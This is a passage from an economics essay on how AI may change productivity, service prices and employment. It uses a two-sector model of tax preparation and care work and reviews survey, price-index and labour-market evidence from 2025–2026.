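Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, look only ten years ahead. They project AI's effect on productivity in 65 American industries, combine the results in a model of the whole economy, and find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Jones and Tonetti cite earlier estimates ranging from less than 0.1 points, by Daron Acemoglu, to 0.7 points, by Aghion and Simon Bunel.

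Filippucci and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity most in knowledge-intensive services and least in manual work, an uneven pattern that produces a cost disease. The resulting drag on growth stays small, however, if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between industries' products is high enough, or if labour and capital can move freely.

The example economy shows how this fits with a fourfold ceiling, because weak links there reduce income only slightly when AI's gains are modest but a lot when they are very large. If AI makes tax preparers 20 percent more productive over ten years, real income rises by 9.5 percent with σ at 1. With σ at 0.5, it rises by 9.3 percent if workers can change jobs and 9.1 percent if they cannot. The differences are small because households still buy the two services in much the same proportions, so neither has become scarce. After a tenfold improvement,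 income is 3.2 times as high with σ at 1. With σ at 0.5, it is 2.3 times as high if workers can change jobs and 1.8 times if they cannot.

The disagreement with AI optimists is mostly about how soon the gains will be large. Coey observes that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines equally across all tasks, but in reality inventors look for the tasks where a machine would save the most money, and those are the weak links. Coey would also model AI as a separate kind of worker that firms can add by investing, and suggests that machines may make people better at bottleneck tasks without replacing them, as note-taking software might for a doctor.

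The cost disease supports the point about inventors. In the example economy, with σ at 0.5, a tenfold improvement in tax preparation raises care from 50 to 76 percent of spending. A machine that helps carers could then be the most profitable one to invent. That incentive should gradually remove weak links that exist because machines are not yet good enough, such as lifting a frail man out of the bath. It does nothing to remove the weak link in judging, which the law reserves for a person, and little where a client wants the carer's company.

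Another critic, on the blog Bayesian Investor, objects mainly to the timing. He was responding to a talk by Jones in which growth reached 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario, and he expects at least 30 percent. He believes that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person around the end of this decade, and that σ between human and machine tasks would then hardly matter because the remaining bottlenecks would be things like energy. He also points out that the data behind the model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI. He may be right about the data, but he extrapolates his date for robots from progress on cognitive tasks, and he says he is assuming that this progress carries over to physical ones.

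He concedes that something may prevent the automation of dementia care, but argues that growth doesn't need it. This is partly a disagreement about what growth means. In the example economy with σ at 0.5, a thousandfold improvement in tax preparation yields about 3,065 returns and 97 units of care. Valued at the original prices, output has grown 32-fold. Measured by how well it satisfies households' preferences, it has grown 3.8-fold. A chained index of real output, which reweights quantities as spending shifts towards care, would show about the same growth as the preference-based measure.

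## Which services AI is making cheaper so far

By late 2026, there was good evidence that many firms use AI and that it saves their workers time, but much weaker evidence that customers pay less as a result. A large fall in price, like the one in the example economy, happens only after several steps, and the process can stop at any of them.

### From exposure to a lower price

Suppose a tax firm charges 300 dollars for a return. A preparer spends four hours on it at 50 dollars an hour, and rent and other overheads add 60 dollars, so the return costs the firm 260 dollars.

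The firm's work is exposed to AI because software could do much of it, but exposure alone changes nothing if the partners forbid staff to upload clients' records. In *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review for the International Center for Law & Economics, Fruits and Stout (2026) discuss a widely used estimate that 19 percent of American workers have at least half of their tasks exposed to language models. They stress that the estimate measures what is technically feasible and does not predict what firms will do.

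A tax firm adopts AI when its preparers start using it. If they use it only to write emails to clients, the firm counts as an adopter in most surveys but still takes four hours to prepare a return.

If the software also reads the client's documents and fills in the forms, a return might take three hours. This saves the firm time, but no money if the preparer is on a salary and has no other returns to do in the hour saved.

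To save money, the firm has to prepare more returns with the same staff or employ fewer people. A return then costs 150 dollars in labour, 60 in overheads and perhaps 5 for the software, or 215 in total. The firm may still charge 300 if its competitors do. If competition forces it to pass on the whole saving, the fee falls by 45 dollars, or 15 percent, far less than the 90 percent in the example economy.

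### Which industries use AI

Adoption is the step with the best data. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of employers whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The table compares the results, from the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), with annual figures for 2025 from the OECD (2026) and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The Eurostat figures are taken from data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. The American figure for health and social care comes from the Census Bureau survey, as tabulated by the consultancy Kent Applied in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

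| Share of firms using AI | United States, May 2026 | OECD, 2025 | EU, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 39.7% | 57.3% | over 60% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | – | – |
| Professional and scientific services | – | 36.8% | 40% |
| Health and social care | 20.2% | – | – |
| Retail | about 14% | – | – |
| Hotels and restaurants | – | – | generally below 12% |
| All firms | 19.8% | 20.2% | 20.0% |

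The near-identical totals are partly a coincidence, because the surveys count different firms. The American survey includes the smallest employers, who use AI least. According to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, Eurostat surveys only firms with at least ten workers in certain sectors, which do not include hospitals or schools. The European figures therefore cannot show how far AI has spread in most trust-intensive services.

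AI use is growing quickly. According to Kent Applied, the American rate rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 25.0 percent a year later. In the OECD's data, hotels and restaurants had the fastest growth of any industry, with 62.5 percent more firms using AI in 2025 than in 2024, though from a low base. But American firms' forecasts suggest that the gap between sectors won't close soon. In May, about 42 percent of information firms and 39 percent of financial firms expected to be using AI within six months, compared with 17 percent of retailers. These forecasts are probably somewhat reliable, since the Federal Reserve (2026) found that firms' expectations at the start of 2025 matched actual use by the end of June.

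Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the Census Bureau has changed its question about AI use. Until November 2025, it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, so a firm that used AI only for bookkeeping did not count. A chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, by the programmer Willison (2026), has a break at that point to mark the change. The Bureau reworded the question again in October 2026. Health care's reported rate of AI use then fell from 27.6 to 24.6 percent within two weeks, probably because of both the new wording and chance.

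Other sources put adoption much higher. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026, over twice the Census Bureau's rate for that month. That figure is based on customers of Ramp, a corporate card company, who are not typical of American firms. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use, but 36 percent of all respondents came from organisations with revenue above a billion dollars, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026).

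Firm size explains part of the difference. Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) reports that weighting the Census figures by employment raises adoption to 32 percent. TechInformed uses firm size to reconcile a rate of 18 percent of firms with another estimate that covers 78 percent of employment. But the Bureau's 32 percent is less than half of 78 percent, so most of the remaining gap must come from who answered and what they were asked.

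### Time saved and money saved

Fruits and Stout summarise several trials that measured how much time AI saves in the services it is most likely to make cheaper. A trial with 453 professionals found that ChatGPT cut the time for writing tasks by about 40 percent. Law students finished legal assignments 50 to 130 percent faster with AI tools, and programmers completed a coding task 55.8 percent faster with them in a laboratory setting.

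The gains are smaller in ordinary work. In field experiments with nearly 5,000 software developers, AI raised the number of tasks completed per week by 26 percent, which cut the labour per task by about 21 percent. Customer support agents at a large American company resolved 15 percent more problems per hour with AI. At one technology firm, accountants who used AI supported 18 percent more clients a week, or about 15 percent less labour per client. That result is a correlation, and accountants who used AI may have differed in other ways from those who did not. All of these studies tested older and much weaker models than those on sale in late 2026, so the gains from current models are probably larger.

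A trial with 300 translators shows that saving time on a service does not necessarily benefit the customer. When translators used a model trained with ten times as much computing power, they took 12.3 percent less time and earned 16.1 percent more per minute. At a fixed fee per task, the time saved would by itself raise earnings per minute by 14 percent. Nearly all of the gain therefore went to the translators, and a client paying by the task would have paid about the same as before.

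Most firms have not noticed any saving. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, about nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They predicted an average productivity gain of 1.4 percent over the next three years. Even if firms passed the whole gain on to customers, it would lower prices by less than half a percent a year.

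Checking AI's output takes up some of the time it saves. The European Central Bank found in June 2026 that 56 percent of workers who used AI completed more work, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Eurozone workers see AI gains but fear job losses*. The others most often blamed the time needed to check and correct its output. Firms also save little money if they keep the same staff and workload. The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, a December 2026 brief on its surveys of employers and workers, reports that most employers expect no AI-related headcount cuts in the near future.

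### Prices in AI-intensive industries

The most direct evidence on prices comes from Highfill and Samuels (2026), two economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the American national accounts. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* compares price growth in 61 private industries from 1997 to 2023. It ranks sectors by how much AI their firms reported using in Census surveys and classifies the top quarter, which covers 11 of the 61 industries, as AI-intensive. This measure is relative, so it distinguishes these industries from the rest but doesn't show how much AI each one uses.

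They treat the years before 2022 as a period without significant AI use and compare price growth in those years with price growth in 2022 and 2023. Average annual price growth rose from 1.2 to 2.3 percent in the AI-intensive industries and from 2.2 to 5.6 percent in the others. The gap therefore widened from 1.0 to 3.3 percentage points, so AI is associated with an estimated slowdown in annual price growth of about 2.3 points relative to the other industries. The standard error is 0.6 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

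Prices in the AI-intensive industries rose almost twice as fast as before, and the gap with other industries widened only because prices there rose even faster.

Highfill and Samuels split price growth into contributions from each input. An input's contribution is its share of the industry's revenue multiplied by the growth of its price. For example, if labour costs equal 35 percent of revenue and wages rise by 3 percent, labour adds about one percentage point to price growth. The remainder reflects TFP, which lowers prices when it rises. The table shows how each contribution changed between 1997–2021 and 2022–23, calculated from the paper's averages.

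| Change in yearly contribution to price growth (percentage points) | AI-intensive industries | Other industries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | −0.13 | +0.99 | −1.12 |
| Materials | +0.17 | +0.36 | −0.19 |
| Capital | +1.94 | +0.96 | +0.98 |
| Services and energy | +0.34 | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| Productivity | −1.24 | +0.91 | −2.15 |
| Total: price growth | +1.08 | +3.36 | −2.28 |

Highfill and Samuels emphasise labour and materials, which together account for about 1.3 points of the 2.3-point difference. Capital offset almost a point of that, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Once capital is included, productivity accounts for nearly all of the difference. A little over half of the productivity gap came from improvement in the AI-intensive industries, and the rest from a decline in other industries.

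The capital row may also mean that firms kept part of their savings. In these accounts, whatever a firm has left after paying its workers and suppliers counts as income from capital, so a wider profit margin looks like more expensive capital. The change in revenue shares is consistent with this. Relative to other industries, labour's share in the AI-intensive industries fell by 1.1 points a year and capital's rose by 0.8.

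Highfill and Samuels say their results do not establish that AI caused the slower price growth. The timing makes it hard to believe that AI caused much of it, since almost a year of the two-year comparison came before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. Willison's chart shows that 3 to 5 percent of firms of every size used AI even in late 2023, under the older, narrower question. Even if a fifth of the firms in the AI-intensive industries had adopted AI, each adopter would have needed to slow its price growth by about 11 percentage points a year to produce the result.

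Inflation after the pandemic is a more likely cause, because it affected the two groups differently. Materials make up about a quarter of costs in the other industries and about 5 percent in the AI-intensive ones, so the comparison is partly between factories and offices. The labour result has a similar weakness. About 0.7 of the 1.1 points comes from workers without a college degree, whose rising pay added much more to prices in the other industries than before. The AI-intensive industries employ few such workers, so this difference would have arisen without AI. The estimate for graduates, whose work AI affects most, is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

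One check partly supports a link with AI. When Highfill and Samuels rank industries by their AI use in 2018 instead of 2022, the price gap is 2.4 points, and the contribution of graduates' pay becomes statistically significant. But the AI in use in 2018 was not the kind that drafts contracts, so the result could equally mean that industries quick to adopt any new technology had slower inflation after the pandemic.

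### Tax returns and child care in the price indexes

These industries are too broad to show how a family's particular bills have changed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes separate consumer price series for tax preparation, legal services, day care, hospital services and home care, and producer price series for many services that firms buy. The relevant comparison is between price growth before and after 2022, because the relative prices of child care and hospital care were rising long before chatbots.

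Labour is about three-quarters of the imaginary tax firm's costs. If its accountants' labour per client fell by 15 percent over three years and the firm passed on the whole saving, its fee would rise about 4 percentage points a year more slowly than otherwise. That change would be noticeable even with general inflation at 3.4 percent, the July 2026 rate reported in CBS News' *AI is driving up consumer prices*. If the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues are right, the effect would be about half a percentage point a year, too small to separate from ordinary fluctuations.

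Even if the price gap had clearly widened since 2022, AI might not be the cause, because day care and home care employ many workers without degrees. Their pay grew faster in Highfill and Samuels' data, which would make these services more expensive relative to legal work or tax preparation even if no lawyer or accountant had used AI. To isolate AI's effect, economists would need to compare services that employ similar workers but differ in how much they use AI, such as translation and in-person interpreting.

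The evidence so far shows a wider gap between broad groups of industries in 2022 and 2023. It does not establish that legal drafting, tax preparation or translation has since become cheaper relative to child care, home care or hospital treatment any faster than before.

Some of the savings from AI may never appear as lower fees. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) reports that in a June 2025 Census survey of households, 4.5 percent of respondents, representing about 12 million people, said they had used AI instead of hiring a person. For them, the price of a letter or a plan may have fallen from a professional's fee to nothing. Official price indexes would miss this saving, just as they would when a family replaces its tutor with a chatbot. The people who used AI instead of hiring someone are a small fraction of the 57 percent who reported some AI use in their household,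 most of whom used it to look things up.

### What AI makes more expensive

AI also raises some prices, at least for now. Data centres compete with phone and computer makers for chips. CBS News reports that rising chip costs have led manufacturers to raise the prices of smartphones, computers and software. AI should make software cheaper, since it writes so much of the code, but the retail price may rise for some time because the machines that run it cost more.

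Highfill and Samuels also point out that AI could raise prices by using a lot of electricity. In their data, energy added no more to price growth in AI-intensive industries than in others, but the data end in 2023, before most of the boom in data centres. Higher prices for power and electronics would make goods more expensive relative to all services. Someone who compared the price of home care with the whole consumer price index could then conclude that the cost disease had weakened, even though the price of care had not changed relative to tax preparation.

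Phillips (2026) reports in the Axios article *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price per token fell steeply during 2026, while the cost of renting the chips that produce the tokens rose. He attributes the lower token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Part of what firms save by using AI may therefore come from losses borne by AI companies and their investors, and could disappear if the price war ends.

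Lower token prices do not always lower the cost of a service, because firms may use more tokens for each job. Suppose the tax firm spends 5 dollars on AI for each return, and the price per token halves. If the firm then doubles its token use by having the software check its own work, it still spends 5 dollars but may get a more accurate return. If its token use stays the same, it saves 2.50 dollars per return.

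Phillips reports that usage has surged but spending on AI has slowed sharply, especially at the firms that use it most. This suggests that more usage is no longer offsetting as much of the fall in price. Changes in AI prices have only a modest effect on the customer. In the imaginary firm, software is 5 dollars of a cost of 215, so even free tokens would cut the cost by about 2 percent, and doubling their price would raise it by the same amount. The three hours that the preparer still spends on each return matter far more to the cost.

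### Schools, clinics and care homes

AI use does not follow the division between services that AI makes cheaper and services that depend on trust. Education, a trust-intensive service, is one of the leading sectors for AI use in the United States, alongside information, finance and professional services, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on national Census data. Agriculture, transport and construction lag behind, even though some of their work, such as parcel delivery, requires little trust.

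AI use in health care is also a little above average. In Kent Applied's figures for the two weeks to 1 November 2026, use in health and social care was 25.3 percent, compared with 25.0 percent for all firms. The sector had been ahead in every earlier survey since November 2025, but its lead is shrinking. Nursing and residential care homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

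EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026) cites a March 2026 Census survey in which health care workers reported less AI use than people in other occupations. The two findings are compatible because one is about firms and the other is about workers. A dental practice counts as an adopter if its receptionist uses AI to answer emails, even if the dentist and the hygienist never use it.

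The visible division in AI use is therefore between desk work and manual work. This partly matches the division between services AI makes cheaper and trust-intensive services, since software firms use AI heavily and care homes use it little. But teachers and carers, who both do trust-intensive work, fall on opposite sides, and couriers fall on the same side as nurses' aides. Heavy AI use in teaching or medicine is also weak evidence that either is getting cheaper. A teacher who plans lessons with AI still teaches the same class, and software that writes a doctor's notes cuts the cost of a visit only once.

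Prices do not yet differ between automated and trust-intensive services in the way the example economy assumes. Prices have risen more slowly in the industries that use AI most than in other industries, but this was already true before 2022, and the widening of the gap since then has plausible causes other than AI.

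## Where the jobs go and what they pay

Labour is the only cost in the example economy, so spending on care equals the number of carers times their wage, and spending on tax returns equals the number of preparers times theirs. If both jobs pay the same, care's share of jobs equals its share of spending. Care therefore employs 76 of the 100 workers when σ is 0.5 but only 24 when σ is 1.5.

A service's share of spending differs from its share of jobs when pay differs between services. If nobody can change jobs and σ is 0.5, carers earn ten times as much as preparers, so the carers, who are half of the workers, receive 91 percent of the spending. The shares also differ when machines replace workers, because part of the spending then goes to the machines' owners.

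### If machines do all the tax returns

Suppose AI needs no preparer at all. Machines complete 500 returns, as many as the fifty preparers managed with AI's help, and all 100 workers provide care. Households must be willing to buy one unit of care for every five returns, so the relative price of care, p, satisfies

0.2 = p^(−σ), or p = 5^(1/σ)

At a σ of 0.5, p is 25. The care is worth 2,500 returns and the machines' output is worth 500, so the labour share is 2,500 out of 3,000, or 83 percent, down from 100 percent before AI. The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ. Its last row measures a worker's pay by the household satisfaction it buys.

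| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in care | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Price of care, in returns | 25 | 5 | 2.9 |
| Labour share | 83% | 50% | 37% |
| Real pay, compared with before AI | 2.8 times | 2.2 times | 1.8 times |

All workers are employed in care in all three columns, even where care receives only 37 percent of spending. Growth in care jobs is therefore weak evidence of whether families want to spend more on care. Nobody goes back to preparing tax returns, because in the time it takes to prepare one by hand, a carer earns enough to buy at least 2.9.

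If the machines' output grows another tenfold, to 5,000 returns, the labour share rises to 98 percent at a σ of 0.5 and falls to 21 percent at a σ of 1.5. Real pay rises to 3.8 times its starting level in the first case and 5.5 times in the second. Pay is higher in the second case, despite the smaller labour share, because total income has no ceiling at a σ of 1.5.

These results assume that all fifty preparers can do care work as well as the original carers, and that the machines' owners divide their budgets the same way workers do. If the owners spend a smaller share on care, pay is lower in every column.

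### Computers and low-paid service work

Something similar happened when computers took over routine office and factory work. In *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs*, Autor and Dorn (2013) found that the share of American working hours in service occupations, such as home health care, cleaning, waiting tables and childcare, grew by about 30 percent between 1980 and 2005, after decades of stagnation or decline. Real pay in these jobs rose by about 11 percent, more than in other jobs open to people without a degree.

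One explanation starts from routine tasks, which follow rules that a programmer can write down. As computers became cheaper, firms used them for bookkeeping and repetitive production work. Most of the people who would have done that work could not become engineers or managers, so they took jobs that required eyesight, manual work and patience. In the model, the outcome depends on two elasticities. If firms can swap computers for routine workers more easily than consumers can swap goods for services, less educated workers end up in services.

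Autor and Dorn compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work. They measured the share of each zone's jobs that were routine-intensive in 1980. Because recent local booms might have affected that share, they also predicted it from the zone's mix of industries in 1950. Computer adoption was higher in zones that started with a larger share of routine jobs, and more of their less educated workers moved into service jobs. Earnings there grew faster at the top and bottom than in the middle, and more graduates moved in.

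The study's strength is that it compares zones, since an ageing population or a national rise in demand for restaurant meals would affect all of them. But rising incomes and inequality could also have contributed, as *The Income Channel to Labor-Market Polarization* suggests.

The pay result has held up less well than the employment result. In a 2015 article, *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, Autor himself noted that around 2000 pay at the bottom stopped growing faster than pay in the middle, although the number of low-paid service jobs kept rising. He argued that almost anyone can do these jobs, so people leaving routine work move into them and hold pay down. Economists also expected pay in routine occupations to fall as computers reduced demand for them, but it did not fall consistently.

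### Which tasks the machine takes

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers could take over. According to Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, the number of American accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million in 1980 to 1.11 million in 2018, while their real hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their real hourly pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

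Autor and Thompson assume that anyone who can do a hard task can also do an easy one, but not the reverse, and that each worker must do every task in the job that machines have not taken over. Automating the easy tasks therefore raises pay and reduces the number of people who can do the job, while automating the hard ones lowers pay and lets more people in. Software took over the accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them with problems that fewer people could solve. It took over the inventory clerks' price calculations and record-keeping and left them with counting and stacking.

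*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares official descriptions of the tasks in 303 occupations in 1977 and 2018. A computer scored a task as expert if its description used rare words that belong to a particular field. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18 percent and its employment tended to fall. Occupations that gained tasks gained both jobs and pay, as they would if demand for their work had grown.

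Autor and Thompson acknowledge a second possible explanation for the employment result. The number of accounting clerks may have fallen because each clerk got through more work and firms wanted only so much accounting. The paper's model rules this out by assuming that demand for an occupation's output is elastic, which is doubtful for something like tax returns, since a family needs only one a year.

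### Nurses, aides and teachers

A hospital nurse keeps records, gives drugs, watches for signs that a patient is getting worse and helps to wash and turn people. If AI takes over the records, which are the easy part for a nurse, the remaining work needs more clinical judgment per hour, so pay should rise and fewer people will qualify. If software spots the signs that a patient is getting worse and tells the nurse what to do, somebody with a few months' training could do much of the remaining work. Hospitals could then hire more people at lower pay if the law allowed it, but nursing licences protect pay by keeping out people who have become able to do the work.

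Automation can remove little expertise from the home care aide's job, since most adults could learn her tasks quickly. She may have more to gain from new tasks. With AI's guidance, she could check a wound or notice a drug interaction, and an employer who now sends a nurse to do this would have a reason to pay her more. Autor and Thompson name health care, law and the skilled trades as fields where AI tools could open valuable work to more people. Nurses could reasonably see this as competition.

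Marking homework is easier for teachers than explaining the material, so software that only marks should make teaching a more demanding job. If software also explains fractions better than most teachers can, the rest of the job is keeping thirty children safe, attentive and getting along. Few adults could do that well, but Autor and Thompson's measure would probably count the change as a loss of expertise, because the remaining work can be described in ordinary words. Comforting a frightened patient also involves no technical vocabulary. The measure is probably least reliable for trust-intensive work, where the skills that buyers value are often hard to name.

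### Young workers since 2022

If AI is moving people out of the services it makes cheaper, those jobs should be getting scarcer. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, looked for this in payroll records from ADP. They followed a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

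From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). In the data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15 percent.

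Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6 percent, and by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly as a helper. A tax firm following this pattern would keep its experienced preparers on the same salary and hire fewer trainees.

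Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Higher interest rates could also explain it, but the gap kept widening long after rates peaked, and it remains when the analysis leaves out technology firms. The sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. In their summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they trace this discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. Much trust-intensive work takes place in these sectors, so the evidence is least settled there.

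Studies elsewhere mostly find smaller effects, though a policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, mentions similar falls in the hiring of young workers in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), which points to a weak market for beginners in general. In Denmark, the economic effects were smaller than 1 percent, according to *AI and jobs* (2025), a literature review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues.

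The findings conflict less than they appear to, because the American 19 percent compares two groups of young people, whereas the Danish figure and the French headcount describe much larger groups, for which Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find little change. The French hiring result follows the same pattern as the American one. The Danish evidence is older, as the review appeared in September 2025, before more capable models came out.

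American industry figures are similarly mixed for the services that AI should be making cheaper. The table uses the October 2026 release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation*.

| Industry | Jobs, October 2025 | Jobs, October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll | 1,126,400 | 1,125,900 | 0.0% |
| Legal services | 1,228,400 | 1,251,200 | +1.9% |
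| Computer systems design | 2,379,700 | 2,354,100 | −1.1% |
| Insurance | 3,007,500 | 2,917,800 | −3.0% |
| Business support services, such as call centres | 643,400 | 622,100 | −3.3% |
| All jobs outside farming | 158.4 million | 159.3 million | +0.6% |

Real tax preparers have not yet fared like those in the example economy. Law firms are growing faster than the economy as a whole, while insurers and call centres are shrinking. An industry can grow or shrink in a given year for many reasons, so the table is better evidence that law and accounting are not losing jobs rapidly than that AI is affecting insurance.

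### Why health care keeps hiring

Health care accounts for most of the recent job growth in the United States. In the 12 months before October 2026, it added an average of 31,000 jobs a month, about 65 percent of the 48,000 added by the whole economy. This share exaggerates health care's role, because job losses in other industries reduce the total. If those losses had been 24,000 a month larger, health care's share would have been 129 percent, even with the same number of new health care jobs.

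Employers then cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The government also removed 78,000 jobs from its earlier figures for September and October. J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026) reports that hiring was flat in every major industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change of less than about 122,000 as statistically insignificant, so this one month does not show that the growth in care jobs has ended.

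Three sectors that use AI heavily did not, taken together, release workers who could have contributed to that growth. Over the year to October, information and finance lost about 218,000 jobs combined, while professional and business services gained 269,000. The three sectors might still have hired more without AI. The price data show no clear sign yet that AI has made other services cheaper, which could have left families with more money for care.

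Ageing is a simpler explanation. Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025) reports that since the end of 2023, jobs in health and social care have grown three to four times as fast as all jobs in the United States, Britain and Japan. It attributes this to ageing populations and pandemic treatment backlogs. Governments pay for much of this care, so hiring also depends on their budgets. None of these causes depends on AI, and the doctors' boom that Helland and Tabarrok describe began in the 1960s.

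Economists could use Autor and Dorn's method to separate the causes of growth in care jobs by comparing places with equally old populations and similar public funding but different numbers of jobs exposed to AI in 2022. If care jobs have since grown faster where more jobs were exposed, AI probably contributed. So far, its contribution looks small.

### What keeps people from moving

When a service shrinks, few of its workers have to retrain if enough are about to retire and young people choose other careers, but this adjustment is slow. Suppose careers in the example economy last forty years, preparers' ages are evenly spread, and every newcomer becomes a carer. Then 1.25 preparers retire each year and are not replaced. At a σ of 0.5, the number of preparers has to fall by about 26 before both jobs pay the same, which takes about 21 years. After ten years, carers still earn 3.6 times as much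 as preparers.

The American evidence suggests that firms are adjusting by hiring fewer beginners. This spares experienced workers but leaves a 23-year-old with an accounting degree looking for other work. She could become a care aide after a short course. To become a nurse, she would need years of further study, a training place and a licence, and she might still be repaying the loan for her first degree.

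An older accountant has more to lose. If she earns $80,000 a year and an aide earns $35,000, she will accept almost any job in accounting, or a long search for one, before she applies to a care agency, where her expertise is worth nothing. Autor and Thompson point out that new kinds of expertise usually don't benefit the people whose old expertise has lost its value, and that displaced factory workers rarely became programmers. They also note that working-class living standards took five decades to start rising after the Industrial Revolution wiped out many skilled trades.

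Care jobs are also tied to a place, because an aide has to be with the client, while an accountant can work remotely. A town that loses its insurance offices may also lose the taxes and customers that paid for its care jobs, and people who own houses there will find it hard to leave. Some people also do not want to bathe strangers or work nights at any wage they are likely to be offered, and some clients would not want to be bathed by them.

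Unemployment rates are consistent with such barriers. In October 2026, 6.4 percent of workers whose last job was in the information industry were unemployed, compared with 3.0 percent in education and health services, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If people could switch easily, a gap of this size should not last. But one month of data cannot show whether the gap has widened since AI arrived.

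Barriers of this kind would affect pay differences within care as well as between care and other work. Suppose the 50 carers in the example are 25 nurses and 25 aides who all earn the same, and households always spend equal amounts on each group. If 25 displaced tax preparers then become aides because nursing school is closed to them, there are 50 aides and 25 nurses, and a nurse earns twice as much as an aide. The cost disease would look severe to a hospital hiring nurses but mild to a family hiring an aide. Easy entry keeps human services affordable, but it also holds down the pay of the people who provide them.

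### Poorer countries

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that 5.5 percent of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with 0.4 percent in low-income ones. Poorer countries therefore have fewer such jobs to lose, but they may lose the chance to create them. Liu (2024), in the World Bank working paper *Generative AI*, calls this "premature de-professionalization". In many developing countries, factory employment peaked earlier and at lower incomes than it had in Europe or America. Liu expects employment in computing, finance and professional services to follow the same pattern, because AI will reduce the number of people those industries need.

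Her model has farming, manufacturing and two kinds of services, and demand for each responds differently to income. In a simulation where AI makes productivity grow 50 percent faster in high-skill services alone, real income after 100 years is only 2.4 percent higher than without AI, and jobs shift to low-skill services. If AI raises productivity in every sector, real income is 19 percent higher. Countries that adopt AI late could end up exporting commodities, with most people working on farms or in low-skill services.

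Liu classes education and health care as "low-skill" because they are hard to trade and not very digital, so a shift from accounting to teaching would count as de-professionalization in her model. All workers in the model earn the same wage, so it cannot show how many well-paid jobs a country would lose. Liu acknowledges that the equal wage is unrealistic and that leaving out capital hides the effects of automation on the labour share.

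In much of Latin America, displaced workers move into informal jobs, which come without legal protection or social insurance. More than two-thirds of workers in Bolivia, Peru and Honduras have such jobs. Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026), in *Cheaper AI, More Informality*, model an economy in which formal firms import AI and informal workers provide local services using only their labour. If AI replaces formal workers easily (a high elasticity of substitution), a 1 percent fall in its price leads firms to want fewer of them, and the informal sector becomes a more important refuge. If AI makes formal workers more useful, the same price fall raises formal employment, wages and investment.

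The informal sector in this model is like care in the example economy because its output depends on labour alone and people can always enter it. The model assumes that workers move freely and that formal and informal jobs pay the same, and it treats all households as one, so it can show when people would move into informal work but not how much worse off they would be there.

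## Who pays for human services: public budgets and households

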